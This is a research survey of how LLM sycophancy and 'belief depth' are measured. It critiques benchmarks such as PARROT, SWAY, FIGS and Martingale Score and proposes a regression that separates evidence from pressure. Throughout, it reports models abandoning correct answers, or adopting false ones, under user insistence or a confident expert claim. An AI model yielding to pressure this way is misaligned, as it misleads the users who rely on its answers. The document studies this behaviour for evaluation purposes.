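*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* repeats the question separately after each of four persuasive messages, and 82.5% of Llama 3.2 3B's changes of answer came after the first. The number of messages before a change therefore gives little information about such a model. It doesn't show whether the probability of the right answer fell from 95% to 45% or to 1%, and it would take much more argument to bring the model back to the right answer from 1%.

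*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* also tested whether models hold to their answers better when they state their confidence with each one, as research suggests people do. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, they gave up their answers more often. GPT-4o-mini kept 18.7 percentage points fewer of its answers on average, while Llama 3.2 3B, which had kept almost none to begin with, mostly did better. Asking for confidence therefore changed how firmly the models held their answers, which is what it was supposed to measure. It also revealed a decline that a record of answers alone would have missed, as confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell step by step before the answer changed.

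The researchers then trained each model on its own failures, after which GPT-4o-mini kept 98.6% of its answers. But every persuasive message in the study argued for a false answer, so a model that ignored users would have scored 100%.

### Users who are sometimes right

Some tests include cases where the user is right. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues) separates changes from right to wrong from changes from wrong to right, but counts both as sycophancy. Çelebi and colleagues report that its overall sycophancy rate was about 58%, and that most of the changes it counted were corrections. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha) instead scores whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

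Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, have a language model play a user who adapts to the replies over five messages. They score the conversation against separate rules, including that insistence alone should not change a supported position and that new evidence should. Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, broke the rule about insistence in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. With a system prompt to prioritise accuracy, the average fell to 5%.

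No model broke the rule about evidence, with or without that prompt. Given the side effects that Shapira and colleagues found with such instructions, though, the evidence in FIGS may have been too obvious to reveal a stubborn model. The test also doesn't measure recovery, because its score reflects the worst turn and a later correction doesn't improve it.

*SPINE* (2026) extends adaptive pressure to up to 25 turns. Adaptive tests resemble real disputes more closely than fixed scripts do, but each model receives different messages. A model that defends its answer well may draw stronger objections than one that gives in at once, so the test may not put equal pressure on both.

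### Probabilities in PARROT

Çelebi and colleagues gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a confident false claim from an expert. In the medical questions, for example, the user claims to be an experienced physician and names a wrong option. The models' settings were otherwise identical. Where token probabilities were available, the researchers converted them into a confidence for each option:

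p(y) = exp(m(y)/τ) / Σ exp(m(y′)/τ)

Here m(y) is the log of the probability the model gives to the label of option y, and the sum runs over all the options. The constant τ stretches or compresses the probabilities so that average confidence matches accuracy on the plain questions.

| Model | Gave the false answer under pressure | Changed to the false answer | Change in confidence, correct answer | Change in confidence, false answer |
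|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 94.0% | 76.3% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80.3% | 70.7% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44.0% | 38.3% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 8.1% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.2% | 3.8% | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6% | 0.9% | about 0 | about 0 |

The first column of results shows the follow rate, PARROT's main score. It includes questions on which the model had already given the same false answer without pressure. GPT-4.1 was counted as following the expert on 133 questions, but it had already chosen the expert's answer on 83 of them. Because the false claim was picked at random from the three wrong options, even a model that ignored it would be counted as following on about a third of the questions it got wrong. For strong models, the follow rate therefore largely measures accuracy. The second column, calculated from the paper's counts, leaves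 out the questions on which the model had already given the false answer.

The expert's claim is also evidence. Suppose such experts are right 90% of the time and their errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. A model that assigns 87% probability to the right answer, GPT-4's average when it was correct, and divides the rest evenly should then raise the expert's option to 55%. Changing the answer would be reasonable, because the model has no information that every expert in the test is wrong. But GPT-4 averaged 95% confidence in the false answers, which would be justified only if the experts were right more than roughly 99% of the time. GPT-4 probably over-reacted, but the follow rate alone couldn't establish this.

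### Opposite nudges in SWAY

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, add a short remark to each question and compare the effects of opposite remarks. When models choose the better of two answers, for instance, the remark is "It's certainly A" in one version and "It's certainly not A" in the other. The score is

S = log₁₀ [(P(A | nudge toward A) + τ) / (P(A | nudge away from A) + τ)]

where τ is now one millionth and only prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means that the model picks A ten times as often when the remark favours it.

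SWAY is one of the few tests that vary the strength of the pressure, using remarks at three levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.05 with "Maybe it's A", 0.76 with "It's probably A" and 1.50 with "It's certainly A". These scores mean it picked A about 1.1, 6 and 32 times as often as it did after the opposite remark.

Stronger wording doesn't always produce more agreement. On contested yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.97 when the remark was "Isn't it certainly the case?", meaning it moved against the user. Part of this may be a misunderstanding, because after "Isn't it certainly not the case?", a "yes" could either answer the original question or agree with the user that the claim is false. All the clearly negative scores come from the yes-or-no question set.

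P is the share of 500 questions on which the model gives answer A, although the notation suggests it is the model's probability for a single question. SWAY therefore still counts answers, which makes extreme scores hard to interpret. The highest score, 5.97 for Mistral Large 3, is what the formula gives if the model chose A on 93% of questions after one remark and on none after the other. If τ were one thousandth, the same answers would score 2.97.

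The score also depends on which answer the researchers track. If 60% of answers are "yes" after a favourable remark and 30% after an unfavourable one, S is 0.30. Tracking "no" instead gives 0.24 for the same behaviour. The difference in log-odds is 1.25 either way, so it would be the better measure.

Bhalla and Gligorić argue that the remarks contain no new facts, so any shift is a response to pressure. But "certainly" could still be weak evidence if the person saying it is usually right when certain. Bhalla and Gligorić also checked that resisting the remarks didn't stop a model from responding to evidence. When Claude Sonnet had to consider the opposite remark before answering, its score fell to nearly zero, but it still responded to evidence on 100 of the contested questions.

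### Sensitivity to social cues

People tell the same story with different signals, such as confidence, distress or a plea for support. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tests how much these signals matter by using eight versions of each item. One is neutral, six add a social cue, and the last tells the model to judge independently. Nine open models gave advice, judged who was in the wrong in a quarrel, and agreed or disagreed with statements that rest on unsupported assumptions.

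Each response is either sycophantic or not, and an item's sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions that disagree. If m of the eight responses are sycophantic, this is

sensitivity = m(8 − m) / 28

The maximum is therefore 0.57, when the responses split evenly, and a single odd response gives 0.25. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 0.234 on the statements. It would average about the same if one response in eight differed on nearly every statement, or if the responses split evenly on 41% of the statements and all agreed on the rest. The average can't distinguish these patterns, and it doesn't show which way the responses moved.

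The effects of individual cues are more informative. In a check on some of the items, asking for reassurance raised the rate of sycophantic responses by 22 percentage points on the statements and 15 on the quarrels. Telling the model to judge independently lowered it by 20 points on the statements and 4 on the quarrels. Expressing distress raised it by 5 points on the quarrels. On the statements, expressing distress lowered the rate by 0.8 points but two paraphrases of that cue raised it by 1.4, so there is little sign that distress matters there.

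Some of the cues are weak evidence. "Other people around me also think this statement is true" supports the statement, and "Some people think I may be wrong" counts against it. A model that weighed these cues properly could therefore get a sensitivity score above zero.

### Which designs come close to an impact coefficient

The scores of these tests aren't interchangeable. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) attribute this to loose use of the word "sycophancy", and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* adds that each benchmark uses its own wording and number of turns. The designs can still be compared by which parts of an impact measurement they contain. The table includes two Bayesian studies, BASIL (Atwell and colleagues) and the latitude experiment (Kumaran and colleagues).

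| Test | Shift recorded | Size of push controlled | Evidence separated from pressure | Recovery tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYCON-Bench, Hong and colleagues | First flip and number of flips | Repeated message in debates | In debates only | No |
| *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* | Answer after each message | By number of messages | No | No |
| FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues | Worst turn, on a four-point scale | No, the user adapts | Yes, by separate rules | No |
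| PARROT, Çelebi and colleagues | Answer and probability of each option | One claim, worded by subject | No | No |
| SWAY, Bhalla and Gligorić | Share of answers | Three strengths, two directions | Mostly, with a check on one model | No |
| SyPS, Huang and colleagues | Sycophantic or not | Different cues without a common size | No | No |
| BASIL, Atwell and colleagues | Log-odds | Same opinion from user and third party | Yes | No |
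| Latitude questions, Kumaran and colleagues | Probability of the first choice | Stated accuracy of the adviser | Yes | No |

The latitude experiment comes close to measuring an impact coefficient, since it records the probability before and after a push of known size. BASIL measures the shift per user opinion. No design in the table tests recovery.

PARROT would be the easiest to re-analyse. Its software saves m(y) for every option, so nobody would have to run the models again if the files still exist. The log of the ratio between the false answer's probability and the correct one's is

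[m(false) − m(correct)] / τ

and the change in this quantity between the two versions of a question is the shift per expert claim. This would reveal differences near 0% and 100% that the published averages hide. The drawback is that halving τ doubles every shift, so comparisons between models depend on how well the researchers fitted it. To convert the result into a shift per unit of evidence, they would have to state the experts' accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

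*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* could provide a series of shifts as the messages accumulate, which the other designs lack. The researchers identified each answer from the log-probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. When those tokens are "Yes" and "No", the difference between their log-probabilities is the log-odds. If the researchers kept the log-probabilities, they could calculate how much each message added to the shift and whether later messages added less. One set of messages relies on repetition, so it could give a rough coefficient for insistence. However, the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident. Other capable models probably also start near 0% or 100%, where log-odds are least reliable.

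SWAY's published scores combine 500 questions, so measuring the shift on each question would require new runs. Using the same remarks on models that expose token probabilities would give a shift for each question and each strength of wording. "Certainly" is a stronger push than "probably", but nobody knows by how much, so the shifts could be plotted over three ordered steps but would not give a slope. SyPS could likewise give a shift for each cue, or a targeted persuasion score if there were more than two possible answers. SYCON-Bench and FIGS are poor candidates for this analysis because SYCON-Bench assigns the model a position in its debates and FIGS gives every model different messages.

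### Whether flip rates are enough

There is a good case for counting only changed answers and not measuring probabilities, because people see a model's answer and usually not its probability. If two medicines are unsafe together, someone who asks whether they can be combined needs the model to keep saying "no" when they argue, and a fall in its confidence from 99% to 90% doesn't change the answer they read. Changed answers are also easy to count in any model, whereas PARROT has no confidence data for five of its 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its tables are inconsistent about GPT-5.

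PARROT's own results support this view. Ranking the 16 models with exact confidence figures by follow rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by the rise in their confidence in the false answer (rank correlation 0.98). Someone choosing between those models would have learned very little from the probabilities beyond what the follow rate already showed.

In the main exception, GPT-4o-mini had a slightly higher follow rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash (18.4% against 17.2%), but its confidence in the false answers rose less than half as much. Its follow rate was higher because it had given more of those false answers before any pressure. Counting only changes to the false answer gives 8.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 12.7% for Gemini, so a better count of flips would have put the two models in the right order without using their stated confidence.

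Flip rates are probably enough for choosing a model that has to withstand a familiar kind of pressure. They are much less useful for predicting what happens under other conditions. If one message lowers a model's probability for its answer from 99% to 90%, ten messages may well change the answer, but a test that stops after one message will record no flip. Flip rates on easy questions are also weak evidence about hard ones, where the model starts closer to 50%. Some people also use the probabilities themselves, such as forecasters who ask a model how likely an event is.

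Including users who are right is still more urgent than recording probabilities. Basta and colleagues included such users, though they recorded only changed answers. Without them, even a test that measured log-odds perfectly would favour a model that never changes its probabilities in response to users.

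## What belief-consistency tests record, and what they leave out

Belief-consistency tests record a model's probabilities and check whether they fit together, either across related claims or from one moment to the next. They need no answer key, so researchers can use them on elections that haven't happened yet and on questions of value. These tests mostly don't measure depth, even though a model that goes from 70% to 20% after an insult sounds inconsistent in the everyday sense.

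### Betting against a model's forecasts

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores a model's inconsistency by the size of the guaranteed profit, or arbitrage, that someone could make by betting at the model's odds. For example, if a model gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and a 60% chance of not winning, anyone who could bet at those odds would make money whatever happened.

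To calculate it, the researchers treat each forecast as the current price in one of Hanson's logarithmic markets. A trader who moves a price from p to q gains ln(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it is false. The score is the largest total profit the trader can be sure of, across every outcome that logic allows. For a claim with forecast f and its negation with forecast g, it is

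score = −2 × ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

With forecasts of 0.5 for the claim and 0.6 for its negation, this gives about 0.01, or one cent. The trader moves the claim to 44.9% and its negation to 55.1%, and earns the cent whether or not the claim is true. In log-odds, 44.9% is halfway between the claim's forecast of 50% and the 40% implied by the negation's forecast. An error of the same size scores higher near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they score 0.057.

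Negation is one of ten checks. The table lists each check's condition and the correlation between its arbitrage score and the forecasters' Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Condition | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
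| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no likelier than either, and at least A plus B minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either, and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
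| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The forecasters ran on eight models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The overall correlations look respectable, but stronger models tend to be better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the arbitrage score predicted accuracy only slightly better than an unrelated exam did. (A second consistency score in the paper, based on statistical sampling, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66.)

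Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that answers related questions and adjusts its answers to remove arbitrage between them. It improved on the consistency checks used to make the adjustments, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training for accuracy had mixed effects on consistency. An 8-billion-parameter model's arbitrage score (lower is more consistent) fell by 15% overall but rose from 0.043 to 0.063 on negation.

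The conditional checks come closest to measuring persuasion, because the model has to say how likely one claim would be if another were true. But they record only this hypothetical answer. A model could correctly answer that the probability of the bridge claim would drop to 44% if a 1900 guidebook omitted the bridge, and then lower it to 20% when a user reports that the guidebook omits it.

### A depth that nobody estimates

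The profit also depends on the market's subsidy, Hanson's parameter b, which Paleka and colleagues set to one dollar for every question and every model. If b were 100, the profit from the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 would be $1.02 instead of one cent. Fixing b makes sense for their purpose because it puts all ten checks in the same unit. But b is the market's depth, so a study of depth would have to estimate b instead of fixing it. The trades are also hypothetical. The model answers each question once, and nobody observes how its answer would respond to a push.

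The most direct successor, *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), removes the market maker. The trader bets at the model's stated probabilities, which stay fixed however much the trader bets, so only a cap on the total stake keeps the profit finite. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader sells half a contract on each for a total of 55 cents, pays out 50 cents on whichever comes true, and keeps 5 cents. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also yield 5 cents, so this score doesn't penalise errors near 0 or 1 more heavily.

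Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 14 related forecasts about a stock's next-day return, for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

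Much of the incoherence arises because a model answers each question without seeing the others. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one message, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) likewise reports that forecasts a model makes separately are usually incoherent. Models have less trouble with simple cases. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two basic checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other.

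In a part of their study that resembles a pressure test, Andrews and Sarkar added a short personal note to the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Some notes raised the model's incoherence about tenfold. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

The second note shows how a coherence test can unintentionally measure pliability. Each question came in its own conversation, so the user's 70% referred to an event in one conversation and to its opposite in another. Suppose a model would normally answer 40% and 60%, but moves a quarter of the way toward the user's figure each time. It will answer 47.5% and 62.5%, and the guaranteed profit will be 5 cents, instead of the zero it would be if the model ignored the note.

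This has two faults as a measure of depth, though. An ideal reasoner that gave the gut feeling a little weight would also look incoherent, because it would have heard different testimony in the two conversations. And if the note had favoured the same outcome every time, an easily swayed model could have moved all 14 forecasts together without creating any arbitrage.

### Predictable changes of mind

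Other tests follow a single probability over time. An ideal reasoner can't expect its probability to rise or fall on average. Before reading the 1900 guidebook, a model that puts the bridge claim at 70% should assign a 48% chance to the book omitting the bridge and a 52% chance to the book mentioning it. An omission would move the model to 44% and a mention to 94%, which average to 70% when weighted by their chances. If the average were higher, the model should have started higher. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

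He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it with a regression over many questions:

change in probability = β₁ × starting probability + β₀ + error

The score is the slope β₁, which is zero on average for an ideal reasoner. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, regardless of the question. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

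The researchers applied the score to questions from forecasting sites, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine learning conference. The six models, among them GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. At a slope of 0.103, a model that starts at 90% gains about eight points more per step of reasoning than one that starts at 10%. When the models debated forecasts, however, 12 of the 18 slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

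More entrenched forecasters were also less accurate. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero went with a Brier score just under 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. He et al. couldn't show the same link for the conference papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy.

Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and supplied a probability after each step. The instructions asked this judge for its own view as an independent observer, so the scores may partly reflect how persuasive it found the reasoning. Other judge models and two human raters gave figures that correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.72 and 0.88, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on one judge, but their figures may also partly reflect how persuasive they found the reasoning.

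The score can't detect a model that yields to every user. Suppose a model's log-odds move by 1 in whichever direction the user pushes, and users push up and down equally often. From 90%, the model moves to 96% or 77%, which average 86.4%. From 10%, it moves to an average of 13.6%. The slope is −0.09, so the model shows no entrenchment, although any user can move it. If users mostly agreed with the model's first answer, the same model would have a positive slope and look entrenched.

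He and colleagues happened to test a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and then withdrew because it was too sycophantic. With step-by-step reasoning and no special instructions, that version scored 0.016 on forecasts and 0.070 on opinions, compared with 0.002 and 0.067 for the 7 May version. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed. A large difference would have been surprising anyway, because the test did not include a user for the model to flatter.

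### Movement and uncertainty

The earlier comparison of squared changes in p with the fall in p(1 − p) comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They call the first quantity movement and the second uncertainty reduction. For a single step from p to p′, the difference between them simplifies to

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1) × (p − p′)

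An ideal reasoner who assigns probability p expects the later probability p′ to equal p on average, so the expected difference is zero. The difference is positive when a probability above 50% falls or one below 50% rises, so a positive average means that the reasoner's probabilities tend to move back toward 50%.

Suppose a model's stated probability goes from 70% to 40% and back to 70%. The movement is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the uncertainty reduction is zero because the model ends where it began. This is only weak evidence of faulty updating, because an ideal reasoner would do the same after strong evidence against the claim and then equally strong evidence for it. A single path starting at 70% would need 14 of these round trips to justify rejecting ideal updating at the 5% level under one of Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, which they consider very cautious. They therefore recommend averaging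 over many paths, with a total movement of at least 3, which would take 17 paths like this one.

People fail the test by a moderate amount. In a 2019 working paper, Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 forecasters who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 political events, and found that the probabilities moved 20% more than uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait, as one would hope for a measure of depth. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal once they had removed very short-lived price changes.

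Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction is an incomplete test of how models respond to pressure. It can't detect a fault in any single step from 50%, because the difference between the two has a factor of 2p − 1, which is zero when the starting probability p is 50%. For example, a model that jumps from 50% to 80% after an insult has a movement of 0.09 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.09, the same as if it had responded to evidence. A model that ignores all evidence also passes, because both values are zero.

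The third gap is the choice of messages. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal only on average over everything the reasoner might have heard. If half of all experiments showed a guidebook that omits the bridge and half showed one that mentions it, the two averages would be nearly equal. But sycophancy tests usually present only arguments against the model's answer. If an experimenter shows only guidebooks that omit the bridge, an ideal reasoner at 70% will have a movement of 0.069 while its uncertainty rises by 0.036, so it will appear to over-react. The Martingale Score has the same problem.

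Noisy readings distort both tests. If a reading is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the drop looks like a change of mind. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* simulated an ideal reasoner with noisy readings and got a Martingale Score of −0.035 and an excess movement of 0.024, though both should have been zero. After corrections for the noise, neither differed significantly from zero. Independent noise always lowers the slope, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

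With the same corrections, the study's five real models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, still over-reacted to new data, most of all to the first batch. He et al. found the opposite, but their step-by-step models were reasoning without new data. The two studies also used different models, but the same model can probably become more confident in a view as it reasons alone and still over-react to new data, in which case neither score would be a fixed property of a model.

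### A different kind of "belief depth"

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) explains that Kabir and colleagues already use "belief depth" in another sense, to mean a model's ability to keep defending a position when someone argues against it. In April 2025, they tested 12 open models, eight left-leaning and four right-leaning, on 19 economic policy statements from the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. One statement was that protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade.

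Kabir and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree with statements, then showed them each statement again with an argument for or against it. They labelled a belief "true" if the model kept its position and "pretending" if it didn't. They ran the test three times, once without special instructions, once with the model playing a left-leaning person and once with it playing a right-leaning person. They counted a model as consistent on a topic if it showed at least one true belief on it and all its true beliefs were on the same side. The left-leaning models were consistent on 58% to 95% of topics and the right-leaning ones on 63% to 89%.

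The share of positions that models kept after an argument was much lower than these percentages. Without special instructions, left-leaning models kept their position in 48% of cases and right-leaning models in 58%. The measure of consistency is also lenient. A model that chose its side by coin toss in each of the three settings, and kept or dropped it by another coin toss, would be consistent on 59% of topics, while three of the left-leaning models scored 58% on this measure.

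This measure records only whether one argument changed the model's answer, not how much argument it takes to move the stated probability by a given amount. As with flip rates, a position that starts near 50% can change after a tiny shift, and the belief is then labelled as pretended. Many of the "pretended" beliefs may have started near 50%, because models were more likely to give way when the meaning of their answers varied more across repeated askings of the same question. The labels also treat every change of mind as a sign of insincerity, but the researchers had asked for strong and realistic counterarguments, and a good argument should sometimes change a sincere view.

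### Coherent but pliable, incoherent but steady

In Hanson's market, the prices of "yes" and "no" always add up to one dollar, whether the liquidity parameter b is 1 or 1,000, but moving them takes more money when b is larger. The market is therefore free of arbitrage at any depth. A model's probabilities can likewise be coherent whether they are easy or hard to move.

Two invented models discuss the bridge claim with users who offer no evidence. A third of the users say "No, you're wrong" and the rest say "Yes, that's right". In each pair of percentages, the first is the model's probability for the claim and the second is its probability for the claim's negation.

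| | Coherent but pliable | Incoherent but steady |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user speaks | 70%, 30% | 70%, 45% |
| After "No, you're wrong" | 20%, 80% | 69%, 46% |
| After "Yes, that's right" | 95%, 5% | 70.5%, 44.5% |
| Guaranteed profit, by Paleka and colleagues' formula | 0 | 2.4 cents |
| Average change in the claim's probability | 0 | 0 |
| Movement and uncertainty reduction | 0.125 and 0.125 | Both almost 0 |
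| Shift in log-odds after the objection | −2.23 | −0.05 |

The pliable model passes every consistency test. Its two probabilities always add up to 100%, nobody can predict which way it will move from its starting probability, and its movement equals its reduction in uncertainty. Yet it treats a bare "no" as strong evidence. Detecting this requires comparing its probabilities with the facts. If its starting probability of 70% was accurate, the claims it moves to 95% would still be true only 70% of the time.

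The steady model fails the arbitrage test before and after every message, losing 2.4 cents each time, but insistence barely changes its stated probabilities. A dogmatic model would be both coherent and steady. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly coherent.

In real models, the two properties may still go together. Dies and colleagues gave factual claims a stability score, which is closer to a measure of coherence than of depth. Less stable claims tended to move more under challenge, but only slightly. A coherence score is therefore at best a weak guide to how far an argument will move a model.

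## A procedure for estimating depth, and what it would add

Measuring how much argument it takes to move a model's stated probability requires sending the model messages of known size and reading the probability before and after. Guo and Cui (2026) came closest to this in *BeliefScope*. They wrote 36 scenarios in 12 fields, such as healthcare and cybersecurity, and gave models relevant evidence about a claim, pressure from an interested party, both, or neither. The messages supported the claim in half the scenarios and opposed it in the other half.

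Their design separates the effect of evidence from the effect of pressure. But they didn't measure the strength of the evidence and applied pressure only once, so the results can't show whether a model moved too far, what happens when a user persists, or whether the shift goes away afterwards. A fuller procedure would measure all three, but nobody seems to have run one.

### Choosing claims and reading the starting point

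Results depend heavily on the subject. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) sent eight current models scripted messages that pushed a chosen answer for three turns. By the end, the models had adopted that answer in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts, 29.7% of those about hard logic puzzles and 77.0% of those about personal choices. In a statistical model of these outcomes, removing the type of task reduced the fit 3.5 times as much as removing the identity of the language model. The style of pressure hardly mattered. The claims should therefore cover several subjects, and a study should report depth for each subject as well as the average.

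The model's starting probabilities for the claims should also range from about 10% to 90%, with as many below 50% as above. The experimenter can use trial readings to select the claims but should discard those readings, because a claim picked for a high reading will tend to get a lower one the next time. Ten or more new readings, each in a separate conversation, give the baseline.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to make the readings agree. In Miller's example, the chance that a model answers a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions, which repeated readings cannot reduce.

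### Randomising the messages

For each conversation, a computer picks one level of every factor at random.

| Factor | Levels | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | For or against the claim | Following the speaker, as opposed to general drift |
| Evidence | None, or an adviser who is right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time | Response to evidence of size 0.41, 1.10 or 2.20 |
| Source | The user, a third party or a document | Extra weight on the user's word |
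| Pushes without evidence | 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 | Response to insistence, and whether it fades |
| What comes next | Unrelated text or a retraction | Recovery |

There are 240 combinations, but each claim needs only a random sample of them.

The direction of the pressure has to vary because models can drift for reasons unrelated to what the speaker wants. Guo and Cui tested their design on simulated data with known effects. When all the pressure pointed one way, they couldn't tell a model following the speaker from a shift that would have happened whichever side the speaker took. Jhang similarly paired sentences that strengthen a hypothesis with sentences that weaken it.

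Varying the direction of pressure also helps distinguish deference from better reasoning. A bare "are you sure?" contains no evidence, but it may prompt the model to rework the question and find a mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models this way after multiple-choice questions. With only 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points even though it also abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. A shift that comes from better reasoning isn't a fault, and it leads to the same answer whichever side the user takes, whereas deference follows the user. The experimenter should also let the model finish its reply, because cutting it short would hide most of the corrections.

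Evidence and pressure should come from the same mix of sources. Ma and colleagues gave four models the same reference text, either as a note or as the user's own opinion. Every model corrected fewer of its mistakes on average when the text came as the user's opinion, and the rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. If all the evidence came from documents and all the pressure from users, a difference between their effects could be due to the source rather than the type of message.

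Some conversations should contain only neutral text of the same length. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) found that giving AI forecasters that search the news five additional balanced articles raised their average forecast by 3 to 7 percentage points. The choice of neutral text can also change the result. Guo and Cui tried two baselines for pressure, one in which the interested party encouraged careful judgement and one in which it gave no guidance. Qwen3-8B's choices moved against the pressure relative to the first baseline, but with it relative to the second. The baseline without guidance is better because encouraging care is itself an intervention.

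### Two coefficients instead of one

The experimenter then fits a regression to all the conversations:

change in log-odds = a + β × evidence + γ × pushes + error

Evidence is the log-likelihood ratio of the messages given to the model, positive if they support the claim and negative if they oppose it. Pushes also have a sign, so −3 means that someone insisted three times that the claim is false. The constant a is the drift that occurs regardless of what the messages argue for. An ideal reasoner has a β of 1 and a γ of 0.

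This procedure extends the regression economists use to estimate Kyle's lambda. *Fill-Side Behavioral Concentration on Polymarket* (2026) adapts that regression to prediction markets. Unlike Kyle's market maker, the experimenter knows which parts of the messages are evidence, so the regression can estimate two coefficients instead of a single lambda.

Earlier work has separated the two responses. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) defines pressure independence (the answer stays the same at every level of pressure) and evidence responsiveness (the answer changes when the relevant facts do), and notes that a model can have the first without the second. *Fooling Yourself* ran a similar regression on people and found that they over-reacted to informative clues and carried over too little of their earlier log-odds. The results didn't support the idea that uninformative clues strengthen existing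 beliefs.

Models also tend to carry over only part of their starting log-odds, so the regression should include the starting point as a third predictor. But a baseline reading that is too high by chance inflates both the starting point and the later fall, which creates a false link between them in the regression. Using half of the baseline readings for the starting point and the other half to calculate the change avoids this.

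The results may depend on the unit. β has a natural unit, but γ is a shift per push, and a push could be a mild sentence or an angry page. To check how much this matters, one could rank the same models by shift per message and by shift per word, and rank them by β with evidence in two forms, such as advisers and coin tosses. If the rankings agree, the choice of unit affects only the reported numbers. If they don't, a model has a separate depth for each form of argument. Li and colleagues' coin experiment suggests that the form will matter, since models gave the same tosses very different weights when they were presented as a sequence and as a summary.

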